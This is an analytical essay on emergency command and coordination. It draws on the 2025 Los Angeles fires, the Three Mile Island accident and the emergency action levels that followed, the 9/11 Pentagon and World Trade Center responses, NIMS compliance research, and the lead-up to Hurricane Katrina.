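In a report commissioned by the Los Angeles County fire department, Citygate Associates found "no failure" by the commanders. With every aircraft grounded, they could not see the fire in the canyons above them, and the order went out before the main front crossed Lake Avenue at about 5 a.m. Judging the order by the main front is generous to the commanders, though, because wind carries embers far ahead of it. A county timeline lists the first confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue at 12:55 a.m., two and a half hours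 before the order.

The 2025 McChrystal review reported that firefighters in the field remembered suggesting, in a call shortly before midnight, that the county evacuate the foothills all the way west to La Cañada, but the commanders did not remember this. In an amendment to its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), the McChrystal Group says that text messages sent just after the call named only two zones, both in Sierra Madre, to the east. The messages weaken the claim that commanders ignored a clear warning, though they do not prove that nobody mentioned Altadena.

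Citygate found no failure, but its most important criticism of the command system is that commanders had no process for stepping outside their strategy and planning for a fire that spread through the town itself. For hours they followed the fire from one neighborhood to the next, as crews in these mountains had done for decades, and between 1 and 2 a.m. the fire outran them. Under ICS, looking ahead is the planning section's job, but the planning cycle focuses mainly on the next shift. Citygate recommends giving one specialist the sole task of advising commanders on whether their strategy is still working.

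### Failures outside the command structure

A commander at the scene could not have fixed several of the other problems. County policies contradicted one another on who could order an evacuation, according to the McChrystal Group, and the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies. The Associated Press (2025) reported that only four people in the county's emergency management office had training on its new alert software. Hydrants in the higher parts of the Palisades ran dry at about 8 p.m. The city recalled its off-duty firefighters at 7:15 p.m., nearly nine hours into the fire. It had too few engines for them, partly because 40 were in the repair yard.

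The two commands also had no control over how crews were divided between the fires. When the Eaton fire started, some crews on their way to the Palisades went to Eaton instead. The regional coordination system that FIRESCOPE designed alongside ICS is used to divide crews between fires, but it cannot increase the number of crews.

Butler, a fire commander who came to the Palisades under mutual aid, testified to the US Senate that the fire was preventable and that leadership, preparedness and command discipline had broken down. The official reviews support much of this, but the county's losses at Eaton make it doubtful that better preparation alone would have prevented a disaster in that wind. The city fire department has since addressed the January 6 decision by changing its staffing policy. FireRescue1 reports that on comparable days the department will now recall all staff and put crews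 on every available vehicle, whatever the cost. For the unified command, the police department mainly proposes that its senior officers train every year with their fire department counterparts.

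## Three Mile Island, 1979: a utility, a regulator and a governor without a shared plan

The organizations around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had never faced a serious accident together, whereas California's fire agencies had a bad fire nearly every year to practice on. The plant was on the Susquehanna River, ten miles from Pennsylvania's capital, Harrisburg. The utility Metropolitan Edison ran it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated it from offices in and around Washington. Richard Thornburgh, who had become governor in January 1979, was responsible for any evacuation. The NRC required an evacuation plan only for the two miles around the plant, while the state wanted its counties to plan for five miles.

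The accident began at 4 a.m. on March 28, when the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They also concluded from a gauge that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing what leaked. The top of the core boiled dry and about half of the fuel melted, though nobody knew about the melting until engineers looked inside years later. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and an engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had urged the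 company to warn operators about cutting back the pumps, but no such warning reached Three Mile Island.

### Wednesday and Thursday

*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, gives the fullest account of the next five days. The commission is usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny.

The utility had the best information and misread much of it. Shortly before 7 a.m. on Wednesday, nearly three hours into the accident, supervisors declared a site emergency. At 7:24 the station manager raised this to a general emergency because of a reading from a radiation monitor in the dome of the reactor building. That morning a technician also measured temperatures in the core, some of them above 2,000°F, but his superiors doubted the readings. Just before 2 p.m. hydrogen burned inside the building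 with an audible thud, and control room staff attributed the pressure spike on their charts to an electrical fault.

The NRC's regional office near Philadelphia did not learn of the accident until its switchboard opened at 7:45 a.m. The plant had called earlier but reached an answering service, which could not find the duty officer because he was driving to work. Inspectors from the office arrived at the plant soon after 10 a.m., and NRC headquarters depended on what they and the utility could report by phone.

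Oran Henderson, the director of the state's emergency management agency, told Thornburgh about the accident at 7:50, after the agency's watch officer had heard from the plant. The mayor of Harrisburg found out at 9:15, when a Boston radio station called to ask what he was doing about the nuclear emergency. At a press conference late that morning, Lieutenant Governor William Scranton passed on the company's assurance that everything was under control. He then learned that the plant had been venting radioactive steam. By late afternoon he was telling reporters that the company had given the state conflicting information.

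Investigators later disagreed over whether the company had hidden what it knew. The NRC's inquiry did not find that managers had deliberately withheld information, but in 1981 the staff of a House committee concluded that managers had withheld facts they knew were serious. Either way, everything the governor knew about the reactor came from people who did not understand its condition or were not describing it fully.

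Thursday seemed calmer. An NRC official told reporters that the danger was over, and late that afternoon Thornburgh announced that there was no cause for alarm. At about 10 p.m. another NRC official called the governor's office to report that a sample of cooling water showed much worse damage to the core than anyone had expected.

There was also an argument on Thursday about who was responsible for a fairly minor decision. The plant's tanks of slightly contaminated waste water were close to overflowing, so the utility began to empty them into the river. The NRC told it to stop. The water was within the legal limits for release, but neither the NRC nor the governor's office wanted to be the one to announce the discharge. Late that night the state's environmental department said in a statement that it had reluctantly agreed to the release.

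### Friday, March 30

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:10 a.m. | A plant supervisor moves radioactive gas between tanks to relieve pressure, knowing that some will leak |
| 8:01 a.m. | A helicopter measures 1,200 millirems per hour, 130 feet above the plant's vent stack |
| About 9 a.m. | The number reaches NRC headquarters without its location |
| 9:15 a.m. | An NRC official phones Henderson to recommend an evacuation |
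| Soon after 10 a.m. | NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie tells Thornburgh that no evacuation is necessary but suggests that people downwind stay indoors |
| 11:40 a.m. | Hendrie apologizes for the mistaken recommendation |
| 12:30 p.m. | Thornburgh advises pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and closes 23 schools |
| 2 p.m. | Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, arrives with a team of experts |

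A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and people near the plant received a little over 100 a year from natural sources. The reading of 1,200 millirems an hour was taken 130 feet above a vent stack, and was alarming only if people on the ground were exposed to the same level.

At headquarters, NRC engineer Lake Barrett had just been asked what would happen if the plant's gas tanks were full and venting freely. He calculated that people on the ground beyond the fence would receive 1,200 millirems per hour. The Kemeny Commission found that within about 15 seconds, somebody relayed the helicopter's reading from the plant. The officials in the room took the matching number as confirmation, and nobody called back to ask where the helicopter had been.

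Their advice would have been sound if they had been right, because federal guidance told officials to consider evacuation once people stood to receive between 1,000 and 5,000 millirems. At 1,200 millirems an hour, a person outdoors would have reached the lower figure in 50 minutes. Denton and other officials agreed on the recommendation and gave it to a colleague to pass on. The colleague called the state's emergency agency instead of the governor.

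Henderson's agency told Dauphin County, where the plant stands, to expect an evacuation order within five minutes. The county's emergency director warned residents over the radio, and fire companies got ready. Meanwhile, the state's radiation experts knew what the reading meant and thought an evacuation would be a mistake. They tried to phone the governor's office and the emergency agency, found the lines busy, and had to deliver their advice in person.

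Thornburgh therefore had a recommendation from the federal regulator that his own staff contradicted, and he could not tell which of them had better information. In a recording of the commissioners' discussion that morning, Hendrie compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". When Thornburgh asked about pregnant women and small children, Hendrie answered that he would get his own family out, since nobody knew what would happen next. Thornburgh based his advice on that uncertainty rather than on a measured dose.

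The governor's advice to leave covered only a few thousand people. About 144,000 left, or 39 percent of everyone within 15 miles, according to Flynn's survey for the NRC, *Three Mile Island Telephone Survey* (1979). The share was 60 percent within five miles and about a third between 10 and 15 miles out, where nobody had advised anyone to leave. Most of those who left gave confusing information as one of their reasons. They went in their own cars, mostly to relatives and friends, without panic and without much help from officials, roughly as Quarantelli's field research would predict.

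### The hydrogen bubble and Harold Denton

By Friday the engineers had realized that a bubble of hydrogen was trapped at the top of the reactor vessel, produced when the hot metal casing around the fuel reacted with steam. At first they worried that the bubble would expand and push water off the core. On Saturday the NRC had a worse fear, that the bubble might explode and break the vessel open. Radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and an explosion would be possible if enough oxygen collected in the bubble.

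Roger Mattson, a senior NRC engineer, collected estimates from laboratories and consultants, some of which indicated that the bubble already held almost enough oxygen for the gas to burn. His colleague Victor Stello, who was at the plant with Denton, thought this was wrong. The cooling water contained a large excess of dissolved hydrogen, which under radiation recombines with any free oxygen to form water, so oxygen could not build up. The reactor's manufacturer had reached the same conclusion. Mattson and Stello were still arguing at the airport on Sunday, April 1, as President Carter arrived to tour the plant. By late that afternoon the NRC's staff had accepted that there was no danger of an explosion, and by Monday the bubble had nearly gone.

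The Associated Press had reported on Saturday evening, quoting a source at NRC headquarters, that the bubble might explode within days. Denton and Thornburgh quickly told reporters that there was no immediate threat. According to the Kemeny Commission, the NRC never tried to tell the public that it had been wrong to fear an explosion.

Carter sent Denton to the plant because Thornburgh had asked for one expert he could rely on. From Friday evening, Denton briefed the governor in person, and the two appeared together before the press. Denton described the reactor, and Thornburgh announced anything residents should do. Metropolitan Edison still held its own briefing on Saturday morning, where a vice president declared the crisis over. Denton disagreed an hour later. After that, the company stopped holding briefings.

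Denton seems to have helped more by being at the site than through his judgment or manner. Reporters found him calm and candid, but he had been part of the group that misread the helicopter reading on Friday morning. By that afternoon he could walk over to the people who had taken a measurement and ask them about it, and the governor could get an answer from someone who had looked. Denton didn't have to command anybody to do this. The utility's staff still operated the reactor, with the NRC reviewing their plans, and Thornburgh kept the decision on evacuation. The arrangement was also fragile. In the bubble story, one other official undid it for a night by talking to a reporter in Washington.

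Officials prepared for a larger evacuation all weekend. The NRC had begun to discuss evacuating out to ten miles and then twenty, so the counties threw out their five-mile plans and started again. A 20-mile zone contained some 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison. The area also had no stock of potassium iodide, a drug that keeps radioactive iodine out of the thyroid gland. A federal official persuaded a manufacturer to start production at 3 a.m. on Saturday, and the first 11,000 bottles reached Harrisburg less than a day later, which was impressively fast but would have been too late for a release on Wednesday.

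### Who was in charge

The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that "an atmosphere of almost total confusion" had dominated the response. It found that people without accurate information had made many of the key recommendations. The five NRC commissioners had no defined role in an emergency, yet for days they debated evacuation among themselves, far from the plant. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace them. It also wanted the utility to remain responsible for managing an accident at its plant, and FEMA, which Carter was then setting up, to take over emergency planning for the surrounding area. Two disaster sociologists, Russell Dynes and Dennis Wenger, worked on the commission's emergency preparedness task force, which Dynes led.

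The NRC hired a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to run its own inquiry, and his report, *Three Mile Island* (1980), was at least as severe. Rogovin's group judged that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management, not hardware, and it also recommended a single administrator. It estimated that the core was within 30 to 60 minutes of a much larger meltdown when an operator finally closed a backup valve on Wednesday morning. Congress kept the five commissioners, but a 1980 reorganization gave the chairman sole charge of the NRC's emergency response.

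Both inquiries describe a shortage of reliable information at least as much as a shortage of authority. No one disputed Thornburgh's legal position or tried to take the decision away from him. A formal hierarchy with the governor at the top would still have received the 1,200 figure without being told where the reading was taken.

The plant had a system for classifying emergencies, and it partly worked. The supervisors reached the state's watch officer within minutes of declaring a site emergency. But they took nearly three hours to recognize that they had an emergency, and declaring one did not commit anyone outside the plant to any particular action.

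### Triggers and automatic duties

A federal task force had already proposed part of the remedy, larger planning zones, in December 1978. GAO urged the NRC to adopt them in a report that happened to come out on March 30, 1979, the day of the evacuation scare. In August 1980 the NRC made an approved emergency plan a condition of an operating license. The NRC and FEMA then published detailed criteria for these plans, known as NUREG-0654.

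Every American nuclear plant now uses the same four emergency classes. An Unusual Event is a possible decline in safety, with no release that would need a response. An Alert means safety has declined substantially or could. In a Site Area Emergency, major safety functions have failed or probably will, but any dangerous release should stay near the site. A General Emergency means the core is melting or about to melt, or officials can expect dangerous doses beyond the site boundary.

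Those descriptions still leave room for argument, so each plant also has emergency action levels. These are specific instrument readings or observable events, each assigned to a class beforehand. A shift supervisor who sees one does not have to decide whether the situation feels like an emergency. Proposals for AI emergencies have also come to depend on finding triggers of this kind.

Many of the levels depend on how many barriers between radioactive material and the public remain intact. The three barriers are the metal casing of the fuel, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. The following example uses thresholds from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), which individual plants adapt. The times are invented.

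| Time | Indication | Class | Latest time to declare | Latest time to notify state and counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | A leak that operators cannot isolate requires the emergency cooling pumps, so the cooling system barrier is lost | Alert | 2:15 | 2:30 |
| 3:00 p.m. | Thermometers above the core pass 1,200°F, so the fuel casing is lost too | Site Area Emergency | 3:15 | 3:30 |
| 3:15 p.m. | Fifteen minutes of recovery procedures have not worked, which counts as a threat to containment | General Emergency | 3:30 | 3:45 |

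The plant must call the NRC right after it notifies the state and counties, and within an hour of declaring an emergency. From the Alert level onward, it must also send the NRC live data from its instruments, so that headquarters no longer depends on someone reading out numbers over the phone. Engineers go to a technical support center near the control room, and repair crews assemble in a separate room. Staff at an emergency operations facility, often miles away, deal with the state and estimate radiation doses. The utility and the governments brief the press from a single joint information center.

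When a plant declares a General Emergency, its notice must also recommend protective action for the public, typically evacuating everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind. Officials decide whether to follow the recommendation. Their sirens and other alerts should then reach nearly everyone in the ten-mile zone within about 15 minutes. In the example, residents would hear by 4 p.m. if officials decided at once, but no rule sets a deadline for that decision. A second zone, 50 miles in radius, covers contaminated food and water.

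This would have helped at Three Mile Island, though probably less than the table suggests. An action level settles in advance what people should do at a given reading, but they still have to believe the reading. Core temperatures at Three Mile Island passed 1,200°F on the first morning, and the people in charge didn't believe the thermometers.

The scheme also depends on local governments that the NRC cannot command. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that eastern Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in planning for the new Shoreham plant. The utility wrote a plan that used its own employees instead. The dispute lasted for years, and Shoreham closed without operating commercially.

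No American plant has declared a General Emergency, the highest emergency class, since the classes were introduced. The NRC's response to Fukushima in March 2011 gave a hint of how it might act under pressure. With poor information from Japan, it advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, five times the distance it plans for in evacuations at home. The advice was based partly on the mistaken belief that a pool of used fuel had boiled dry.

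### The rules in 2026, and exercises that follow a script

The NRC has been rewriting its rules under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It issued eight proposals in July and August 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. One, issued on July 1, combines 17 changes to reactor licensing, and Power Magazine lists emergency preparedness among them. According to the NRC's announcement, the proposal would make "performance-based" emergency planning available to all reactor types. The agency adopted this approach in 2023 for small and novel reactors. It lets a plant's operator show in drills that it can do what an emergency requires, instead of meeting each detailed planning standard. The plant's planning zone can also be smaller than ten miles if the calculated doses are low enough.

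The NRC will also consider a rule meant to ensure that evacuation and other protective actions in a General Emergency do more good than harm, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*, because long displacement can kill vulnerable people. Dozens of hospital and nursing home patients died during or soon after the evacuation around Fukushima. Such a rule would make officials weigh the risks of radiation and displacement under time pressure, which automatic triggers are partly meant to avoid. The weighing could be done in advance and built into the recommendations, but it would have to cover cases as uncertain as the one Hendrie faced.

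If regulators rely more on performance, the quality of the exercises matters more. Each plant holds a large exercise every two years, in which the NRC evaluates the plant's staff and FEMA evaluates the state and counties. James Lee Witt, a former director of FEMA, reviewed the plans around the Indian Point plant for New York State in 2003. His firm concluded that the plans were designed more to comply with regulations than to protect people, and that the exercises were of limited use for finding weaknesses.

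The NRC came to agree with part of this criticism. Exercise scenarios usually moved up through the emergency classes in order and ended in a large release, because this let evaluators check every function in one day. Participants learned what to expect, and in 2011 the agency warned that this predictability could train them to respond to the script. It began to require more variety over an eight-year cycle, including attacks, sudden escalations and accidents with no release.

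An exercise also leaves out the public, so planners have to assume how people will behave. In 2013 GAO noted that evacuation estimates assumed 20 percent of people just outside the ten-mile zone would leave without being told to. Around Three Mile Island, about a third had done so. GAO recommended that the NRC find out more about what these people would do.

Real events have exposed more ordinary gaps. In 1990 a truck at the Vogtle plant in Georgia backed into a power line support while one reactor was shut down for refueling, and a backup generator failed to keep running. The staff declared a Site Area Emergency, but the loss of power had also disabled the control room's dedicated phone link to the state and counties, and some notices went out late.

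## September 11 and the national mandate

After Three Mile Island, federal rules required nuclear plants to plan for accidents with the governments around them. For most other emergencies, American cities and counties could still organize the response largely as they liked. On September 11, 2001, hijackers crashed airliners into the Pentagon, in Arlington County, Virginia, and into both towers of the World Trade Center in New York. The governments around Washington had adopted ICS as their common system that March. New York had a mayor's directive on who should command, but its fire and police departments still worked separately.

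### The Pentagon

The plane hit the Pentagon at 9:37 a.m., and Arlington County's fire department had established a command by 9:41. According to the county's after-action report, which is based on interviews with about 475 participants, Fire Chief Edward Plaugher left the command to an assistant chief, James Schwartz, so that he himself could deal with the press and find outside help. Their department had 266 uniformed members, but the response brought thousands of people from more than a dozen jurisdictions to a military building that was also an FBI crime scene.

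Many of these people already knew one another. Fire and police agencies around Washington worked together at presidential inaugurations and international conferences, and they were preparing for another conference that month. The FBI's Washington office had kept a liaison position for the area's fire departments since 1998, and Special Agent Chris Combs, a former New York firefighter, had built up the office's partnership with Arlington's fire department.

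At 9:55 Schwartz ordered everyone out of the damaged section. Part of it collapsed two minutes later, but no responders were injured. At about 10:15 Combs told him that another hijacked plane was 20 minutes away. Combs had heard this from his office, which was in touch with air traffic authorities, and he confirmed it with the nearby airport's control tower over a borrowed radio. Schwartz moved the crews to a highway overpass and kept them there until he heard that the plane had crashed in Pennsylvania.

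Around midday the FBI set up its own command post elsewhere and took Combs along. Schwartz then had to clear the site twice more because of unidentified aircraft, which turned out to be carrying the attorney general and the director of FEMA. These false alarms exhausted the crews and interrupted the firefighting. Combs later returned at Schwartz's request. The FBI had a place in the command structure throughout, but this seems to have helped less than having one well-connected agent next to the commander.

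The District of Columbia's fire department stayed partly outside the command structure. An Arlington County dispatcher asked the Fairfax, Alexandria and District departments for identical sets of vehicles and told all three to hold them at a staging area. Fairfax and Alexandria did so, but the District's department went straight to the fire with about three times as many units as requested. It kept its own command throughout, although its crews worked well beside the others. Cell phones were of little use in the first hours, and the radio channels were overloaded.

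Arlington County calls the response successful "by any measure". That verdict needs some caution because senior representatives of the participating organizations reviewed the draft. But the 9/11 Commission also judged the response mainly a success in *Heroism and Horror*, the emergency response chapter of its 2004 report.

### The World Trade Center

In New York, the first plane struck the North Tower at 8:46 and the second struck the South Tower at 9:03. The South Tower fell at 9:59 and the North Tower at 10:28. Two months earlier, Mayor Rudolph Giuliani had updated his directive naming an agency to command each type of emergency. But the fire and police departments each considered themselves operationally autonomous, and they ran the response from separate command posts. The mayor's emergency management office was supposed to coordinate them. Its headquarters was on the 23rd floor of another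 building in the World Trade Center complex, and it had no backup site. The staff evacuated at about 9:30, before any other agency's liaison had arrived.

The fire chiefs in the North Tower lobby could not see the damage more than 90 floors above them. Police in helicopters could see it, but their reports did not reach the lobby. One chief told the Commission that people watching television knew more than he did. The fire department had a command van that could receive the helicopters' channel, but it was in the garage for repairs, and the backup van lacked the equipment.

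The officer running the police rescue teams saw the South Tower fall, and by 10:00 he had ordered his teams out of the North Tower and told them why. A fire chief in the lobby also ordered an evacuation within a minute of the collapse, without knowing that the South Tower had fallen. Some firefighters never heard the order over the crowded radio channel, and others heard it but stopped to rest or stayed to help people who could not walk. Police officers on their way down told firefighters to leave, and at least one of those officers thought that some firefighters refused to take orders from police. At 10:08 a helicopter pilot warned that the North Tower would not last much longer, and it collapsed 20 minutes later.

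The attack killed 343 members of the fire department, 37 Port Authority police officers and 23 city police officers. The Commission said there were too many variables to estimate how much harm the poor coordination had done, so the firefighters' deaths cannot simply be blamed on the split command. No helicopter pilot predicted the fall of either tower before the first one collapsed. A fire department boat on the Hudson immediately reported that collapse on the department's own dispatch channel, but the chiefs had just abandoned every command post and nobody at the site received the message. A joint command post would have helped only if it had survived the collapse and could get messages up the stairwells.

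The 9/11 Commission concluded that poor coordination had not hurt the evacuation of civilians. Of the 2,052 dead occupants whose workplace it could establish, only 110 worked below the floors the planes hit. Poor communication with 911 operators was a more serious problem. By 8:57 the fire chiefs had decided that both towers should be evacuated, but nobody told the operators this, or that rescue from the roof was impossible. For the next hour, operators often kept advising callers to stay where they were. This may have led to deaths on the upper floors of the South Tower, where one staircase was passable at first.

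### What the comparison can support

The Commission itself wrote that the two experiences "are not comparable", and the physical differences are large.

| | Pentagon | World Trade Center |
|---|---|---|
| Where the planes struck | Low on a five-story building | About 1,000 feet up two 110-story towers |
| First collapse | Part of the building, after 20 minutes | A whole tower, after 56 minutes |
| Site | No other buildings close by, fairly easy to seal off | A 16-acre complex in the middle of a city |
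| Length of the fire and rescue operation | Ten days | 102 minutes until both towers had fallen |
| Command | One commander, with one fire department partly outside | Separate fire, city police and Port Authority police commands |
| Responders killed | 0 | 403 |

Schwartz could see the building from his command post and had all afternoon to add sections and branches. He did not gather all the organizations to explain ICS and announce a full unified command until 6 p.m. By then, both New York towers had been down for more than seven hours. Even a well-rehearsed unified command might not have had time to form in New York.

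The Commission attributed the success of the Pentagon response to ICS, a regional approach, and trust between the responders. Arlington had all three and New York had little of any, so comparing them cannot show how much ICS contributed by itself. The District's fire department, in the same region as Arlington, ignored the same instructions that Fairfax and Alexandria received, which is some evidence that ICS was not enough on its own.

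### Directive 5 and the grants

Before the 9/11 Commission issued its report, Bush (2003), in *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5*, told the secretary of homeland security to create a single National Incident Management System for emergencies of any cause or size. The system had to cover ICS, unified command, multi-agency coordination, training, and standard ways of classifying equipment. Secretary Tom Ridge released the system on March 1, 2004, according to the City of Paris, Texas' *National Incident Management System (NIMS)*. The Commission's report, published that July, recommended that every emergency agency adopt ICS and that agencies responding together form a unified command, according to Firehouse's *9/11 Report Cites Need For Unified Command*.

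Directive 5 ordered federal departments to adopt NIMS. The federal government cannot simply order a county sheriff to do the same, so the directive required federal agencies, from fiscal year 2005, to make adoption a condition of the preparedness grants they awarded, as far as the law allowed. It did not change anyone's legal powers or the military chain of command. California's fire agencies had spent years negotiating the terms of ICS, but most of the organizations that NIMS covered received those terms already settled.

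The condition took effect gradually. In the talk *Just How Standard is the NIMS Standard?*, Jensen (2011), an emergency management researcher at North Dakota State University, describes local adoption as voluntary in 2005 and required for preparedness funds from 2006. Hurricane Katrina, the first major test of the new system, therefore struck before most local governments had to use it.

Suppose a county of 40,000 people has one emergency manager, who is also the coroner. The county board passes a resolution adopting NIMS. Deputies, firefighters and road crews take free online FEMA courses that introduce ICS and NIMS and end in multiple-choice tests. The manager then answers a federal questionnaire for the whole county, including the hospital and the sheriff's office, which the manager has no power to command. A sample of the compliance measures takes up 24 pages of Jensen's doctoral dissertation,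 *Emergency Management Policy* (2010). If the answers are good enough, the county remains eligible for its grant. The county reports on its own compliance, whereas federal evaluators observe the exercises at nuclear plants in person.

The example is plausible. In Jensen's dissertation survey, 42 percent of county programs had a single employee, and 54 percent of managers held other county jobs, including coroner and animal control officer. Most counties expected $40,000 or less in federal preparedness money that year.

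FEMA revised NIMS in 2008 and again in 2017. The 2017 edition greatly expanded the guidance on emergency operations centers and renamed "Command and Management" to "Command and Coordination". ICS remained the standard organization at the scene.

### Compliance on paper

A county that reports its own compliance to get money has an obvious reason to report favorably. Jensen and Youngs, in *Explaining National Incident Management System (NIMS) Implementation Behavior*, liken the arrangement to a fox watching a chicken coop. In earlier fieldwork, Jensen interviewed county managers in three states in 2007 and reached the scene of a tornado within 24 hours in 2008. These and other small studies found that counties, and agencies within the same county, used the system differently.

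To find out how common this was, she surveyed a national random sample of county emergency managers in the winter of 2009–10. Of the 973 she contacted, 355 (36.5 percent) replied. They rated their counties' use of NIMS from 0 to 5, where 0 meant no use, 1 minimal use, 3 use with modifications, and 5 use as designed. The table gives the percentage who chose each score.

| | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 | 5, as designed | No usable answer |
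|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to implement NIMS | 3.2 | 19.4 | 32.4 | 35.3 | 9.8 |
| Actually implements NIMS | 7.8 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 21.4 | 10.7 |
| Implements it in small events | 13.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 10.7 |
| Implements it daily | 17.0 | 36.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 | 11.3 |

Across all the questions, the average county scored 3.59 for what it intended to do and 3.24 for what it did. Jensen's *The Current NIMS Implementation Behavior of United States Counties*, the published version of these results, concludes that such wide variation may limit the value of NIMS as a national foundation, especially in large disasters.

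Still, few counties ignored NIMS, and about half scored 4 or 5 for using it. The main weakness is daily use, as it was in California when ICS failed at the Pacoima fire.

The survey has other limits. Managers were judging the behavior of many organizations they did not run. The online questionnaire also kept malfunctioning, and colleagues in at least five states advised managers to skip it, so Jensen finished the survey by mail. Online and mailed answers did not differ significantly, but that comparison cannot show how the managers who never replied would have answered. Jensen also did not measure whether counties that altered NIMS handled emergencies any worse. Dropping posts that a tiny county could never fill may be sensible, but two neighbors could alter the system in incompatible ways and find out only during a flood. The survey could not show how often that might happen.

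Jensen and Youngs explained 43 percent of the variation in counties' actual use of NIMS. Counties followed the design more closely when their managers thought NIMS was clear, solved a real problem, and came with support and credible penalties. Use was also higher where local organizations believed in it, worked well together, and had enough staff. Neither the size of the grant nor whether the manager worked full time predicted use. These are correlations, and people who like a policy may also be inclined to call it clear and say they follow it.

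Asked about the grant condition, managers tended to agree that failing to implement NIMS had consequences (3.8 on a five-point scale). They were close to neutral on whether anyone would catch them (3.2) and whether their counties would implement it without the money (2.9). The grants probably produced resolutions and course certificates more reliably than skill.

The evidence from police departments is similar. Bauer (2009) surveyed Wisconsin law enforcement agencies for a master's thesis, found problems in both large and small ones, and wrote that NIMS training fades without regular practice or use. Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, complains that police pay more attention to the federal requirement to adopt NIMS than to whether officers can do the jobs in it. It cites Baltimore, where reviewers of the response to the April 2015 unrest recommended that police deployments follow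 the basic ICS principles on chain of command, span of control and unity of command. Adopting those principles had already been a condition of federal grants for about nine years.

### Whether a fire-service tool suits everyone

Some researchers doubt that better compliance would solve the problem. In 1990, Wenger, Quarantelli and Dynes questioned whether ICS suited every kind of emergency. Firefighters are used to ranks, crews and direct orders, but people who work for hospitals, charities and public works departments are much less used to them. Volunteers who arrive on the day of an emergency may not even know that a command system exists.

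In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined nine disasters that involved federal urban search and rescue teams. They found that ICS could be useful for a range of response work, but that it worked best when its users already formed a community, the tasks were routine for them, and new groups were doing little improvising. They expected the attempt to make ICS a comprehensive principle for managing disasters to fall short. Search and rescue teams are specialists who train to common standards, so the study examined ICS under fairly favorable conditions, which makes the doubts about other users more persuasive.

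The Pentagon response met these conditions fairly well. The main responders knew one another, and most of the early work was firefighting, rescue and medical care on an unusual scale. The conditions also resemble those that allowed California's fire agencies to agree on ICS.

Firefighters have noticed the problem too. *Examining the utility of ICS*, a fire-service research project, starts from the complaint that organizations with widely different missions have been pressed to adopt the system. California's state fire agency often had to share a unified command with partners who did not know ICS and seemed uncomfortable using it. Jensen and Thompson reviewed the research on ICS and found little of it, but what they found suggested that the system may have limited usefulness.

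Defenders of ICS reply, first, that it was never just a wildfire tool. According to EMSI, the designers were considering floods, high-rise fires and chemical spills early on, and by 1976 they had renamed the "Suppression and Rescue Section" the Operations Section to suit any hazard. This shows what the designers intended, but they could have been wrong about where ICS would work.

The better reply is that the failures come from poor training. An officer who passed an online test four years ago and has never run a planning meeting has not really tried ICS. Bauer's findings support this, as does the difference a trained management team made to the Los Angeles police response in January 2025. The California commanders Cole surveyed used ICS constantly and rated it highly.

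*The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015) attributes the system's problems to how it changed over time, rather than to its original design or its users. It argues that ICS changed as agencies used it on increasingly routine wildfires, and that later revisions weakened important management functions. One concern is long-range planning. The Eaton fire gives this some support, since commanders there had no process for planning beyond their current strategy. If the paper is right, more training in the current version would only partly address the problem.

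The two camps are often arguing about different things. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2017) attributes their conflicting verdicts to differences in what kind of system they think ICS is, the scale of the disasters they have in mind, and how well people put it into practice. A fire chief thinking of a 40-engine brush fire and a sociologist thinking of a flooded city could both be right. The camps also distrust each other's evidence. *Icehotel or Wonderland?*, an article on rethinking NIMS, reports that practitioners fault academic critics for lacking real-world insight, and that others unfairly dismiss practitioners' accounts as anecdotes.

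Nobody seems to have done the kind of study needed to separate bad training from bad design. Outside evaluators would have to score organizations' skill with ICS before an emergency, then compare their performance in emergencies of similar size. If training is the problem, a well-drilled hospital or police force should do about as well with ICS as a well-drilled fire department. If Buck and his colleagues are right, even skilled users should struggle once the tasks are new and many of the helpers are strangers.

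The study would also need people who had trained separately and first met at the emergency, to distinguish the effect of training from the effect of already knowing each other. Management teams that take over the response to disasters far from home could provide such cases. Defenders would have to say beforehand how much training is enough.

Even clear evidence in favor of training would not fully vindicate the design of ICS. EMSI reports that the designers wanted a system simple enough for the "common man" and close to each department's daily routine. If a county with one part-time manager cannot maintain the skill on a $40,000 grant, ICS falls short of that standard there, even if it works well for the Los Angeles fire departments.

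## Hurricane Katrina: a national plan that existed on paper

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on August 29, 2005, about 18 months after the federal government released NIMS. The levees around New Orleans broke, and water covered about 80 percent of the city. The White House's review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), counted at least 1,330 deaths across the Gulf Coast. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) put the total above 1,500.

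The White House and Senate reports disagree on several points. The White House review did not assess the state and local governments, and WUTC's *White House Report* (2006) describes it as less critical than the review a House committee had published a week earlier. The Senate committee interviewed more than 325 witnesses and found fault with every level of government.

### The plan and the workshop

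The federal government adopted the National Response Plan in December 2004. The 600-page plan divided the federal response into 15 kinds of work, each with a lead agency. The Department of Transportation would find buses, for example, and the Forest Service would fight fires. FEMA, by then part of the Department of Homeland Security, would coordinate the other agencies but had no buses, trucks or ambulances of its own.

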